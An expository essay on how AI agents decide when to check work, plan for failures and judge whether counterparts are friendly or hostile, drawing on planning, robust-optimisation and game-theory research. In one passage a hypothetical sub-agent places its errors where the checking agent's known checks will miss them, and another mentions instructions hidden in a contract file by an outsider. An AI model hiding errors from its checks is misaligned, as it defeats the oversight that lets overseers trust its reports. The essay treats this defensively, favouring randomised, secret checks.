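There is some evidence that crude rules for deciding when to check work. Dip, Zhou and Zhang trained a gate to decide which of a small model's answers to check, set its threshold on one collection of maths problems, and applied it unchanged to an easier collection. It checked 3 per cent of the answers and raised accuracy from 93.4 to 94.5 per cent, while checking all of them brought no improvement. A much simpler gate, based on signals such as whether the model had run out of space before finishing, did equally well there and came within 0.4 points of the trained gate on the harder problems. Those signals are informative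 because only 15.8 per cent of the unfinished answers in the easier set were right, compared with 95.7 per cent of the finished ones. Giving the model more space for its first attempt worked about as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens, so a check should also have to beat spending the same tokens on improving the original work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) likewise used one fixed cut-off for coding agents, sampling alternative actions whenever a score that took little compute fell below 0.2.

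A fixed policy loses more when conditions vary more. Ding and colleagues trained one model on a file-reading task, and it learned to always test the file's format first. A second model, trained with explicit probabilities, adapted to the costs but scored only 3.5 per cent higher. In a question-answering task where the cost of looking things up varied widely, always looking things up scored 0.213 per question, never looking anything up scored 0.226, and an untrained model given estimated probabilities scored 0.293.

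A fixed threshold can also go out of date as the counterpart changes, and an agent that has stopped checking won't notice. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adjusting the thresholds as results come in. The agent gives every answer a cheap score, accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends the rest to an expensive check. It also sends a small random share of the high and low scores to the expensive check, since it would otherwise never see the errors it was accepting. For the sales agent, this means sending an occasional summary to the paralegal even while its estimate of p is 2 per cent. Each of these checks loses €56 on average if that estimate is right, but they allow the agent to find out if it is wrong.

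## Choosing how many failures to plan for

When a check shows an agent that a counterpart has failed, the agent's options depend on what its plan allowed for. The agent could plan as though everything will work and make a new plan when something doesn't. It could prepare for a few selected failures, or assume that every counterpart will fail whenever failure would do the most harm. Researchers in automated planning have tried all of these, as well as a compromise in which the designer limits how many failures the plan must handle.

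### Replanning after a failure

In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition tested programs on problems in which actions have uncertain results. Most entrants reasoned about the probabilities, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored them. It first rewrites the problem so that each action has only its most likely result. It then passes this version to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, and carries out the resulting plan. If an action leads to an unexpected state, FF-Replan runs FF again from there (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007).

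This works well when mistakes are easy to undo. Fourteen of the competition's 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and the usual mishap was a dropped block or a trip to the wrong city. On 12 of the 14, FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 runs. It didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran a later version on its problems. That version succeeded in 77 per cent of runs on average, against 54 per cent for the official winner.

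The later version treats each possible result of an action as a separate action that the planner can choose. This helped with a travel problem in which each step had only a small chance of finishing. The original version assumed that the steps would never finish, so it found no plan and failed every run, while the later version succeeded every time. The change also makes the planner more optimistic, because it can base its plan on whichever result helps reach the goal, however unlikely.

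Neither version copes well with mistakes that can't be undone. In one problem, only one of two routes had spare tyres, and a flat tyre with no spare ended the run. Both versions reached the goal in 7 runs out of 30, while the best entrant reached it in all 30. Yoon and colleagues attributed FF-Replan's success to the speed of FF and to competition problems that mostly didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

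Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems test whether planning for failures in advance works better than replanning after they happen. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices, not only luck, must affect which route it takes. At some point, the agent must also choose between two actions that could both still succeed but carry different risks of a dead end, a state from which it can't reach the goal.

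In one simple example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring the ladder back, while climbing down without it carries a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result of each action ignores the possible fall and chooses to climb because that plan is shorter, and replanning cannot help once the person has fallen.

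An agent that moves customer records to a new database has a similar choice. It can delete the old records as soon as the copy command returns, or count the rows in the new database first. Deleting at once is quicker, but if the copy was incomplete, the agent can't recover the missing records by making a new plan.

FF-Replan also had an advantage that tool-using agents often lack. After every action, the competition's server sent it the true state of the world, so it always knew when to replan. An agent that receives a truncated table with a success code has no reason to replan.

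### Preparing for selected failures

The dead ends that make FF-Replan fail are the extreme case of the failures Pryor and Collins thought worth preparing for, which are the ones that are hard to recover from. They proposed plans with branches, such as "try Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland". Their planner, Cassandra, includes explicit decision steps where the agent chooses a branch, and it plans separately for the steps that gather the information for each decision. In this example, the driver has to find out whether Western Avenue is blocked before choosing a road.

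Cassandra didn't decide which failures deserved a branch, but the arithmetic from the previous section extends to this easily. Suppose a failure has probability p, recovering without preparation costs R, recovering with it costs B, and preparing costs c. The branch is worth having if

p·(R − B) > c

In the sales report example, suppose the manager has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable on the day. Finding another approver at the last minute would cost €2,000 in delay, while arranging a deputy in advance costs €20 and removes the delay. The expected saving is €100, which is more than the deputy costs, so the agent should arrange one. Suppose the database also has a 5 per cent chance of being down, but waiting for it costs only €50. Preparation could then save at most €2.50 on average, so the agent should do nothing in advance and replan if the database goes down.

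This rule covers one failure at a time, so it is harder to apply when failures can combine. The value of having a deputy, for example, may depend on whether a problem with the database has already used up the spare time.

### Planning for the worst everywhere

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a number of stages T. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). For the sales agent, a state might record which figures it has and how much time is left. Let v_t(s) be the best expected total reward from stage t onwards. One can calculate it backwards from the last stage:

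v_t(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′) ]

The best plan can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and Nilim and El Ghaoui pointed out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) that estimates of these are often far from accurate. Their paper and Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming*, from the same year, developed the *robust* MDP, in which the designer supplies an *uncertainty set* of all plausible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. This is like planning against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the most damaging probabilities in the set.

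With no restriction on the uncertainty set, even calculating the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard. Researchers therefore usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the opponent chooses separately in each state. The backward calculation then works again, with a minimum over the uncertainty set inside the maximum over actions. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary calculation. Worst-case planning therefore need not take much more computation than ordinary planning, and its main drawback is that the resulting plan is too cautious.

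Assuming that the opponent chooses separately in each state makes the calculation easy, but it also makes the agent cautious, because everything can go wrong at once. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, each of which fails independently 5 per cent of the time. All 20 will fail about once in 10²⁶ runs, but an agent using a rectangular model that lets any call fail will prepare for that case. The assumption also discards knowledge about how states are related. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the same unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states, but a rectangular set lets the opponent make it high in one state and low in the other. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) covers an even more pessimistic form, in which the opponent chooses separately for every action in every state. Because this form can give overly conservative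 policies, researchers have proposed two weaker ones, which the paper also covers.

### Capping the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, keep the opponent but limit how often it can act. For each state, the designer supplies the expected probabilities and rewards, written p⁰ and r⁰, and an uncertainty set U_s of possible deviations from them. The opponent can depart from the expected values in at most D stages of the run. D is the *deviation budget*, the largest number of deviations the plan is built to withstand. With D = 0 the agent assumes that everything will work, and with D = T it plans for the worst at every stage. (Engineers apply a similar limit in k-resilient controllers, which come up later.)

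The agent sees each deviation after it happens, so it always knows how many the opponent has left. This number, d, becomes part of the state. Let q be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

q_t(s, d, a, p, r) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d)

After the last stage, v is zero. When the opponent has no deviations left, the agent solves the ordinary problem:

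v_t(s, 0) = max_a q_t(s, 0, a, p⁰, r⁰)

When d is at least 1, the opponent can either leave the expected values alone and keep its budget, or deviate and have one fewer:

v_t(s, d) = max_a min { q_t(s, d, a, p⁰, r⁰), min_{(p, r) ∈ U_s} q_t(s, d − 1, a, p, r) }

The agent takes the action with the highest value, given that the opponent will choose whichever option is worse for it.

Suppose an agent must make four tool calls. For each, it can use an ordinary tool, which costs 1 if it works and 10 (including the repair) if it fails, or a guaranteed tool, which always costs 4. The recursion also works for costs, with the maximum and minimum swapped. The table gives the lowest worst-case cost and the tool the agent should use next.

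| Calls left | No deviations left | One deviation left | Every call may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, ordinary | 4, guaranteed | 4, guaranteed |
| 2 | 2, ordinary | 8, guaranteed | 8, guaranteed |
| 3 | 3, ordinary | 12, either | 12, guaranteed |
| 4 | 4, ordinary | 13, ordinary | 16, guaranteed |

Suppose the agent has four calls to make and the opponent has one deviation. If the agent tries the ordinary tool first and it works, that call costs 1 and the other three cost 12 in the worst case. If it fails, that call costs 10, but the opponent has no deviations left, so the other three cost 3. The total is 13 either way. Starting with the guaranteed tool costs 4 + 12 = 16, so the ordinary tool is the better first choice. An agent that thinks every call may fail uses the guaranteed tool all four times.

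The table also shows that, oddly, if the first two calls succeed, the agent switches to the guaranteed tool for the last two, although nothing has gone wrong. Only a deviation uses up the budget, so after each success the agent plans for the same number of deviations in fewer calls, which makes the remaining calls look riskier. A designer can avoid most of this by recalculating the budget as the number of remaining calls falls.

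The running time is O(T·D·|S|·|A|·(|S| + M)), where M is the work needed to find the opponent's most damaging choice in one state. The ordinary recursion takes time proportional to T·|S|²·|A|. If M is small, the work grows roughly in proportion to the budget D, even though the number of possible failure patterns grows much faster, because the algorithm only has to track the current state and how many deviations remain, not which calls failed.

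Mannor and colleagues also extend the method to small deviations, which each count as a fraction of a deviation against the budget. A database that answers a little late might count as a tenth of a deviation, and one that goes down might count as a whole one. The designer still has to specify what a component can do in a single deviation, from stopping to returning false data.

### Deviations the agent cannot see

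The calculation is easy only because the agent sees each deviation. Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which the opponent fixes all the deviations in advance, based on the agent's policy, and the agent never observes them. This version is NP-hard, even when each uncertainty set is just a line between two points. (If only the rewards are uncertain, and the sets are simple enough, an efficient solution exists again.)

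The opponent is weaker in the hard version because it must commit to its deviations in advance. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states and the opponent has a budget of one deviation. An opponent who reacts to events can wait to see which state the agent reaches and use the deviation there. One who commits in advance has to pick a state, and the agent may never visit it. If the agent can see deviations, it only has to track the current state and the number of deviations left, so it can solve each stage separately. This doesn't work in the hard version, where the agent can't see deviations and one fixed set of them affects every route the run could take.

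Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which it is reasonable to assume the agent sees deviations. There may be an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or the result may be so unlikely under normal conditions that the agent can safely count it as a deviation.

A tool call that times out alerts the agent to the failure, but some failures are silent. If a database ignores a date filter and returns a believable total, the agent carries on with the wrong figure and without updating the number of failures it plans for. An agent that relies on the recursion therefore needs checks that reveal most deviations. Some checks have value that a calculation for a single decision would miss, because detecting a deviation also tells the agent how many more to prepare for.

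### How much protection costs

To test the method, Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. It can hold 20 items and expects about 10 customers a day, but on random days a rush brings 20. The shop pays to store unsold stock and pays a penalty for customers it can't serve. Each cost rises with the square of the number of items or customers. Over 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, ignoring rushes (D = 0) and preparing for one every day (D = 100) both did worse than using a suitable budget in between. Setting D to about the expected number of rushes gave results comparable to those of the best possible policy, which was given the probability of a rush.

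The idea of a budget comes from earlier work on optimisation, in particular Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). One of their examples is a choice among 200 items to load under a weight limit of 4,000, where each item's weight can differ from its estimate by up to 10 per cent. Their method protects against any Γ of the items being at their heaviest at once. With no protection, the best load is worth 5,592. Full protection reduces this by 5.5 per cent, to 5,283. Setting Γ to about 37 reduces it by 1.5 per cent, to 5,506, and the chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.57 per cent.

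That is a good trade-off, but I doubt that agents will usually get one as good. The guarantee assumes that each weight varies independently and is as likely to be too low as too high, so light items partly make up for heavy ones. Tool calls don't balance out this way, because a call that works as expected doesn't repair one that failed.

A designer can also guard against failures without choosing how many to plan for. In *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, a paper from the early 1990s, Pimentel and Brem gave their planner a "robustness factor" that reduces the value of an extra point when the score is already high. They tested it on a robot that stacks slippery blocks and scores more for putting valuable blocks higher. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the average score from 32.06 to 31.50 but reduced the standard deviation from 9.67 to 6.82. The more cautious plan could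 reach at most 43 points, against 51 for the other, but it needed only two successful moves to put the most valuable block in its final place. This approach requires the probability of each outcome, whereas the recursion with a deviation budget can run without probabilities.

Preparing for even one failure can bring most of the benefit. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, divide the results of each action into normal ones and exceptions. Their planner uses the full probabilities until k exceptions have occurred, then assumes that no more will follow. If k exceptions do occur during a run, the planner makes a new plan that allows for k more. The original FF-Replan is the case k = 0. Unlike Mannor and colleagues, who plan against an opponent, Pineda and Zilberstein minimise the average cost.

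Tests of the planner used a simulated racing car that sometimes skids or accelerates in the wrong direction. The table gives the range across three finish lines, with one result of each action treated as normal.

| Exceptions planned for | Extra cost compared with the best policy | Planning time, as a share of planning with the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19–35% | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.8% |
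| 2 | 1.0–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Allowing for one exception removed most of the extra cost and still took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to plan with the full model. Allowing for three exceptions helped only a little more, and for one finish line it took longer than planning with the full model.

The outcome a planner treats as normal can matter as much as the number of exceptions it plans for. Pineda and Zilberstein also used a driving problem from Little and Thiebaux in which only some places have a spare tyre. With k = 0, a planner that treated a flat tyre as an exception reached the goal in 30, 10 and 4 of 50 runs on the first three problems, and never on the other seven. A planner that assumed a flat tyre after every move kept to the roads with spares. It succeeded in all 50 runs on nine of the ten problems, and ran short of planning time on the tenth. But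 Pineda and Zilberstein warn that treating the worst outcome as normal would work poorly in the racing car problem, because the planner would avoid risks it could easily recover from.

### A budget for twenty tool calls

Suppose an agent must make 20 tool calls, each of which fails independently 5 per cent of the time, and the designer wants a budget that will be large enough in at least 95 per cent of runs. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for this. If the call at stage t fails with probability α_t, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of failures is no more than

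Σα_t + ⅓ ln(1/δ) · (1 + √(1 + 18 Σα_t / ln(1/δ)))

Here the α_t add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, and δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. The formula gives 1 + 1.00 × (1 + √7.01), or about 4.6. Failures come in whole numbers, so the budget is 4.

The formula holds for any mix of failure probabilities with the same total. When every call has the same probability of failing, the binomial distribution gives the exact answer. The probability of exactly j failures is C(20, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁻ʲ, where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j calls fail. Adding these probabilities gives the last column below.

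| Budget D | Failure patterns covered | Chance that the budget is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 21 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 211 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 1,351 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 6,196 | 99.7% |
| 20 (no cap) | 1,048,576 | 100% |

The exact answer is therefore 3. With D = 3 there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 patterns, about a thousandth of the total without a cap. That is still too many for an agent to write out a branch for each, but the recursion only has to keep four values for each state at each stage, one for each possible number of remaining deviations.

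If every failed call takes ten minutes to repair, an agent with a budget of 3 has to set aside half an hour. Without a cap, it would have to set aside three hours and twenty minutes. With D = 0, it would set aside nothing and finish late in almost two out of three runs.

A budget of 1, the expected number of failures, would follow the rule that worked in the shop simulation, but about a quarter of runs would have more failures than that. The simulation measured average performance, and a shop that runs out of stock one day can carry on the next. The larger budget makes more sense when having more failures than planned would mean missing a fixed deadline or reaching a dead end.

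Mannor and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no information about how the uncertain parameters are distributed. The recursion needs none, but the formula for choosing D uses the failure probabilities. If the calls actually fail 10 per cent of the time, a budget of 3 will be enough in only 86.7 per cent of runs. An error in the estimated rate still does less damage here than it might in a model that uses the rate at every step, because D only changes in whole numbers.

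### Failures with a shared cause

Both the formula and the binomial calculation assume that calls fail independently. But tool calls often share a network, a login or a provider, and a fault in any of these can make many calls fail together. Suppose the network is bad on one day in ten. On those days each call fails half the time, and on other days none fail. Each call still fails 5 per cent of the time on average, so a log that records only the failure rate will look the same. But a budget of 3 is now too small in about 10 per cent of runs, up from 1.6 per cent. To cover 95 per cent of runs, the designer would need a budget of 10.

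Sometimes a larger budget doesn't help. If all 20 calls use one login, and it has expired in 5 per cent of runs, either every call fails or none do. A budget of 0 failures is enough in 95 per cent of runs, and raising it to 19 doesn't improve that figure. The designer would do better to check the login before the run starts.

This also weakens the case against planning for the worst everywhere. The chance of all 20 calls failing was one in 10²⁶ only because the calls were independent. With a shared login, they all fail in one run out of twenty, and a designer who dismissed that as absurd would be badly wrong. The recursion doesn't depend on independence, so the plan will still withstand any D deviations, but the estimated probability of having no more than D is no longer valid.

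Older planners had the same weakness. Cassandra assumes that sources of uncertainty are independent, and Pryor and Collins didn't allow one source to affect the results of more than one action. A network fault that disrupts two steps would have to appear in the plan as two unrelated faults.

One remedy is to budget for the causes of failure rather than for failed calls. Suppose the 20 calls go to four services, five calls to each, and each service has an independent 5 per cent chance of being down for the whole run. A single outage then causes five failed calls, so a budget of three failed calls is enough only when all four services are up, which happens in 81 per cent of runs. A budget of one failed service is enough in 98.6 per cent of runs, and it covers only five patterns (no service down, or any one of the four down). To set such a budget, the designer has to know which calls depend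 on the same service, and the four services must not share a network or a data centre.

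## Choosing how friendly or hostile to suppose a counterpart

A person or another AI agent might choose when to fail, unlike a service that goes down 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the sub-agent in the sales example gets 2 of its 40 contract summaries wrong, and the sales agent always checks the ten largest contracts. If the errors fall at random, the check catches at least one of them 44 per cent of the time. If the sub-agent knows which contracts are checked and wants its errors to go unnoticed, it can keep them to the other 30, and the check catches neither. A sub-agent that wanted to help would take most care over the 30 unchecked contracts, so any errors would fall among the ten that the sales agent checks.

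The error rate is 5 per cent in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the counterpart reacts to the agent's strategy, and in whose favour. With a deviation budget, the agent assumes a limit on how often the counterpart deviates, but still assumes that each deviation comes where it does the most harm. If the sales agent instead checks ten contracts at random and keeps the selection secret until the summaries are in, it has a 44 per cent chance of catching an error, wherever the sub-agent places the errors.

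### Friend or foe

An early method for learning agents gave every other player one of two labels. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, built on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the value V of the state it reached. With a second player, each entry covers a pair of actions, and the agent needs some assumption about the other player's action before it can say what a state is worth. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give Littman's two rules for a two-player game:

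Friend: V(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Foe: V(s) = max over P, min over a₂, of Σ_a₁ P(a₁) · Q(s, a₁, a₂)

With a friend, the agent picks the best pair of actions and assumes the other player will do its part. With a foe, it assumes the other player will respond with whatever is worst for the agent, so it chooses a probability for each of its own actions, because a foe can exploit a fixed choice. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalled turning to game theory because of a video game called "sumo". Ordinary Q-learning could not have produced a good strategy, since a player needs some random behaviour to fool the opponent.

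Suppose the sales agent can reconcile its invoices jointly with a customer's agent. This saves €1,000 if the customer's agent does its share and nothing if it doesn't, while working alone saves €400. If the sales agent labels the customer's agent a friend, it expects to save €1,000 and chooses joint work. If it labels the customer's agent a foe, it expects joint work to save nothing and works alone. If it instead estimated the probability that the customer's agent would do its share, it would choose joint work whenever that probability was above 40 per cent.

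Shoham and colleagues objected that the method's guarantees cover very few games. The proof for friends requires a joint action that is best for everybody, and the proof for foes requires a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The condition must also hold for the agent's estimates throughout learning, which Shoham and colleagues thought extremely unlikely and hard to verify in advance. They found few natural games that qualify beyond those in which the players' interests coincide or are directly opposed. The agent's dealings with the manager who has the sales bonus fit neither description, because both want the report finished on time but she would like the figure to be too high. In his retrospective, Littman doubts that games with such mixed interests can be "meaningfully solved". *Analysis of Soft Friend or Foe Reinforcement Learning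 Algorithm in Multiagent Environment* evaluates a later variant that blends the two labels according to how closely the players' returns move together.

### A scale from hostile to friendly

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, replaced the labels with a single number, β. In their game, the agent chooses an action x, the environment (which can include any counterpart) chooses an action z, and the agent receives U(x, z). Each side starts from a habitual strategy, written Q(X) for the agent and Q(Z) for the environment. These are now probabilities of actions, unlike the Q in Q-learning. Each side then reacts to the other and arrives at a new strategy, P(X) or P(Z). The objective function is

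J = Σ_x,z P(x) · P(z) · U(x, z) − (1/α) · D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) · D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the agent's expected payoff. The other two penalize each side for departing from its habits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P · log(P/Q), which is zero when the two strategies are the same and grows as they become more different. α sets how strongly the agent can react, and β sets how strongly the environment can.

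The sign of β determines whether the environment helps or opposes the agent. If β is positive, the environment chooses P(Z) to make J as large as possible. If β is negative, it makes J as small as possible, and the last term becomes positive, so departing from habit is still penalized. The size of β determines how far the environment will depart from its habits. Near zero it hardly departs from them, and at exactly zero it ignores the agent's strategy. As β grows in either direction, the penalty for departing shrinks, and the environment approaches a perfect friend or a perfect enemy.

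To find the environment's best response, hold the agent's strategy fixed and let U(z) = Σ_x P(x) · U(x, z) be the agent's expected payoff when the environment plays z. Setting the derivative of J with respect to P(z) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives log(P(z)/Q(z)) = β · U(z) + a constant. Therefore

P(z) = Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)) / N

where N is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one action gives the agent a payoff one unit higher than another, the environment multiplies its usual odds of choosing that action by e^β. This is 2.7 at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = −1. The agent's own best response has the same form, with α in place of β. Ortega and Legg prove that there is always at least one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

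The formula contains the agent's strategy P(X), not the action it takes on a given occasion. It therefore describes a counterpart that has learned the agent's habits, by experience or by spying, rather than one that waits to see each move before acting.

### When it pays to be predictable

Ortega and Legg's main example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. In each round, the machine hides a reward of 1 behind one arm, and the agent earns it by pulling that arm. By default, the machine puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6.

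An agent that flips a fair coin to choose an arm has an expected payoff of 0.5 wherever the reward is. The factor exp(β · 0.5) is therefore the same for both arms and cancels, so the machine places the reward with its usual probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The agent earns 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 at every value of β.

Another agent pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and arm 2 for the next 500. It pulls each arm about as often as the coin-flipper does, but the machine can predict its choices. At β = 1, the chance of finding the reward behind arm 1 while the agent is pulling it is 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6), or 0.64. For arm 2 it is 0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4), or 0.80, and the average is 0.72. At β = −1, the chances are 0.20 for arm 1 and 0.36 for arm 2. The table also gives results from the same formula for an agent that always pulls arm 2.

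| Machine | Coin flip | Each arm half the time, by a fixed rule | Always arm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Indifferent, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hostile, β = −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Very hostile, β = −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Being predictable helps an agent when its counterpart is friendly and hurts it when the counterpart is hostile. If the machine is friendly (β = 1), an agent that flips a coin for fear of a foe earns 0.30 less per round than it would by always pulling arm 2. If the machine is very hostile (β = −2), always pulling arm 2 earns 0.33 less per round than flipping the coin. When the machine must be one of these two types, always pulling arm 2 beats the coin only if the chance of a friendly machine is above 52 per cent. If the possible foe is milder (β = −1), 32 per cent is enough.

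If the sales agent supposes that the sub-agent is friendly, it should announce which contracts it will check and what format it wants the summaries in, so that the sub-agent can prepare. If the sub-agent may be following an outsider's instructions, the sales agent should choose the contracts at random and announce nothing.

A friend can also change which option is best. Ortega and Legg tested an agent on a four-armed bandit with average payoffs between −0.2 and 0.2, where the arms with higher averages had less variable payoffs. When the bandit was indifferent, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest average. When it was hostile, the agent had to spread its pulls across the arms. When it was friendly, the agent settled on a single arm, but as β rose it switched to arms with lower averages and more variable payoffs, because a friend can raise those payoffs more easily. An agent that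 treats a friendly bandit as indifferent will stay with the arm that has the highest average.

We can test whether a counterpart is reacting to an agent's strategy. If it isn't, then once we know the agent's action, knowing the agent's strategy as well doesn't help predict what the counterpart will do. For example, the coin-flipper and the fixed-rule agent pull each arm equally often, so only a reactive machine pays them differently. Estimating β takes a longer record and requires assumptions, such as that the counterpart's attitude stays the same. Those assumptions are part of the question of how to revise trust.

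*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this problem for the learning agents of the time. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend guesses the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In another, a foe puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. In the third, the placement is random. One agent, A2C, learned to randomise its choices and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Another, Rainbow, did well with the friend, but in the foe's room it learned to walk into a wall until a random move built into its training sent it left or right. This worked until the training schedule had cut random moves to about 1 per cent, when Rainbow became predictable again.

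A single β is limited because it measures the counterpart's attitude entirely in terms of the agent's payoff. The outsider who hides instructions in a contract file wants money, and may not care whether the sales report is right. The manager helps with one part of the task and hinders another. Such counterparts have goals of their own, and the agent can sometimes win their cooperation by being predictable. Game theorists study an extreme case called program equilibrium, in which two players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself gives a self-interested opponent a reason to submit the same program.

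### Relying partly on a model of the counterpart

An agent often knows more about a counterpart than whether it is generally friendly or hostile, for instance because it has worked with an earlier version. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) asks how far an agent should rely on a model based on such knowledge. In the paper's example, the designer of an opposing poker program has probably made small improvements to it. The agent expects 75 per cent of hands to go as they did with the old version, and wants protection against whatever happens in the other 25 per cent.

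A *restricted Nash response* is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of a modified game. Before each hand of this game, a hidden random draw decides whether the opponent must follow the agent's model of it, which happens with probability p, or may play any way it likes. The restricted Nash response is the best response to the model when p = 1, and an ordinary equilibrium strategy that ignores the model when p = 0. The ordinary equilibrium strategy is the safest choice in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

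In the invoice example, suppose the model predicts that the customer's agent will do its share 90 per cent of the time. If that model applies with probability p and the customer's agent otherwise does nothing, joint work is worth p × €900, so the sales agent should choose it when p is above 44 per cent.

Johanson and colleagues measure a strategy's exposure by how much more it can lose than equilibrium play against the opponent best suited to beat it. They prove that no strategy with the same or less exposure gains more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. In the modified game, the agent's result is p times its result against the model plus (1 − p) times its result against an opponent that exploits it fully. A strategy with no more exposure would do at least as well against the exploiting opponent. If it also gained more against the model, it would do better overall,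 which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already the best reply in that game.

Johanson and colleagues ran their tests on a two-player form of Texas Hold'em poker and measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model from observed hands, typically about five million. They then computed a best response to the model and a restricted Nash response, choosing p to keep exposure to around 100. The table covers four of the seven. "Others" is the average against the remaining six programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5.

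| Program modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: others | Restricted: against it | Restricted: others | CFR5 against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

The best responses won heavily against the program they were built for and lost to most of the others. Even A60, a very weak player, beat every best response built for a different program. Against the weakest programs, the restricted strategies won much less than the best responses built for them, though they still won about six times as much from A60 as CFR5 did. They came out ahead on average against the rest.

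The restricted strategies also coped better with small changes in the opponent. S1239 differs from S1399 only in how long its designers ran the computation that produced it. Against S1239, the best response built for S1399 won 75, while the one built for S1239 won 106. The corresponding restricted strategies won 105 and 111. This is encouraging for an agent whose sub-agent has just had a minor update, because being slightly wrong about the counterpart reduced the restricted strategy's winnings very little.

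Johanson and colleagues then built players that could switch among four of these strategies during a match. They tested the players against two competition programs that none of the strategies had been designed for. The player with restricted strategies won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the player with best responses did poorly. They considered this the more realistic test, since a player seldom has a model of its exact opponent.

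They report that the trade-off curve bends sharply, so giving up a little performance against the model greatly reduces exposure. Expecting the same curve elsewhere would be risky. In poker the players' interests are directly opposed, so an agent that plays safe gives up only its chance to exploit the opponent's mistakes. The sales agent can also lose the benefit of working together if it plays safe.

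### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Someone has to choose a value for β or p, and sometimes there is too little evidence to justify any particular number. One response is to use *maxmin expected utility*, which extends the approach of robust MDPs to any decision. The agent finds each action's lowest expected payoff over all plausible probabilities, then takes the action for which that payoff is highest.

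*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball, and they tend to prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for both colours implies that red and black each have a chance below one half in the second, but the two chances must add up to 1.

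A set of probabilities does explain it. If a person thinks the chance of black in the second urn could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, a bet on either colour there has a lowest expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. The general rule values an option f at

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the set of probabilities, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average under P.

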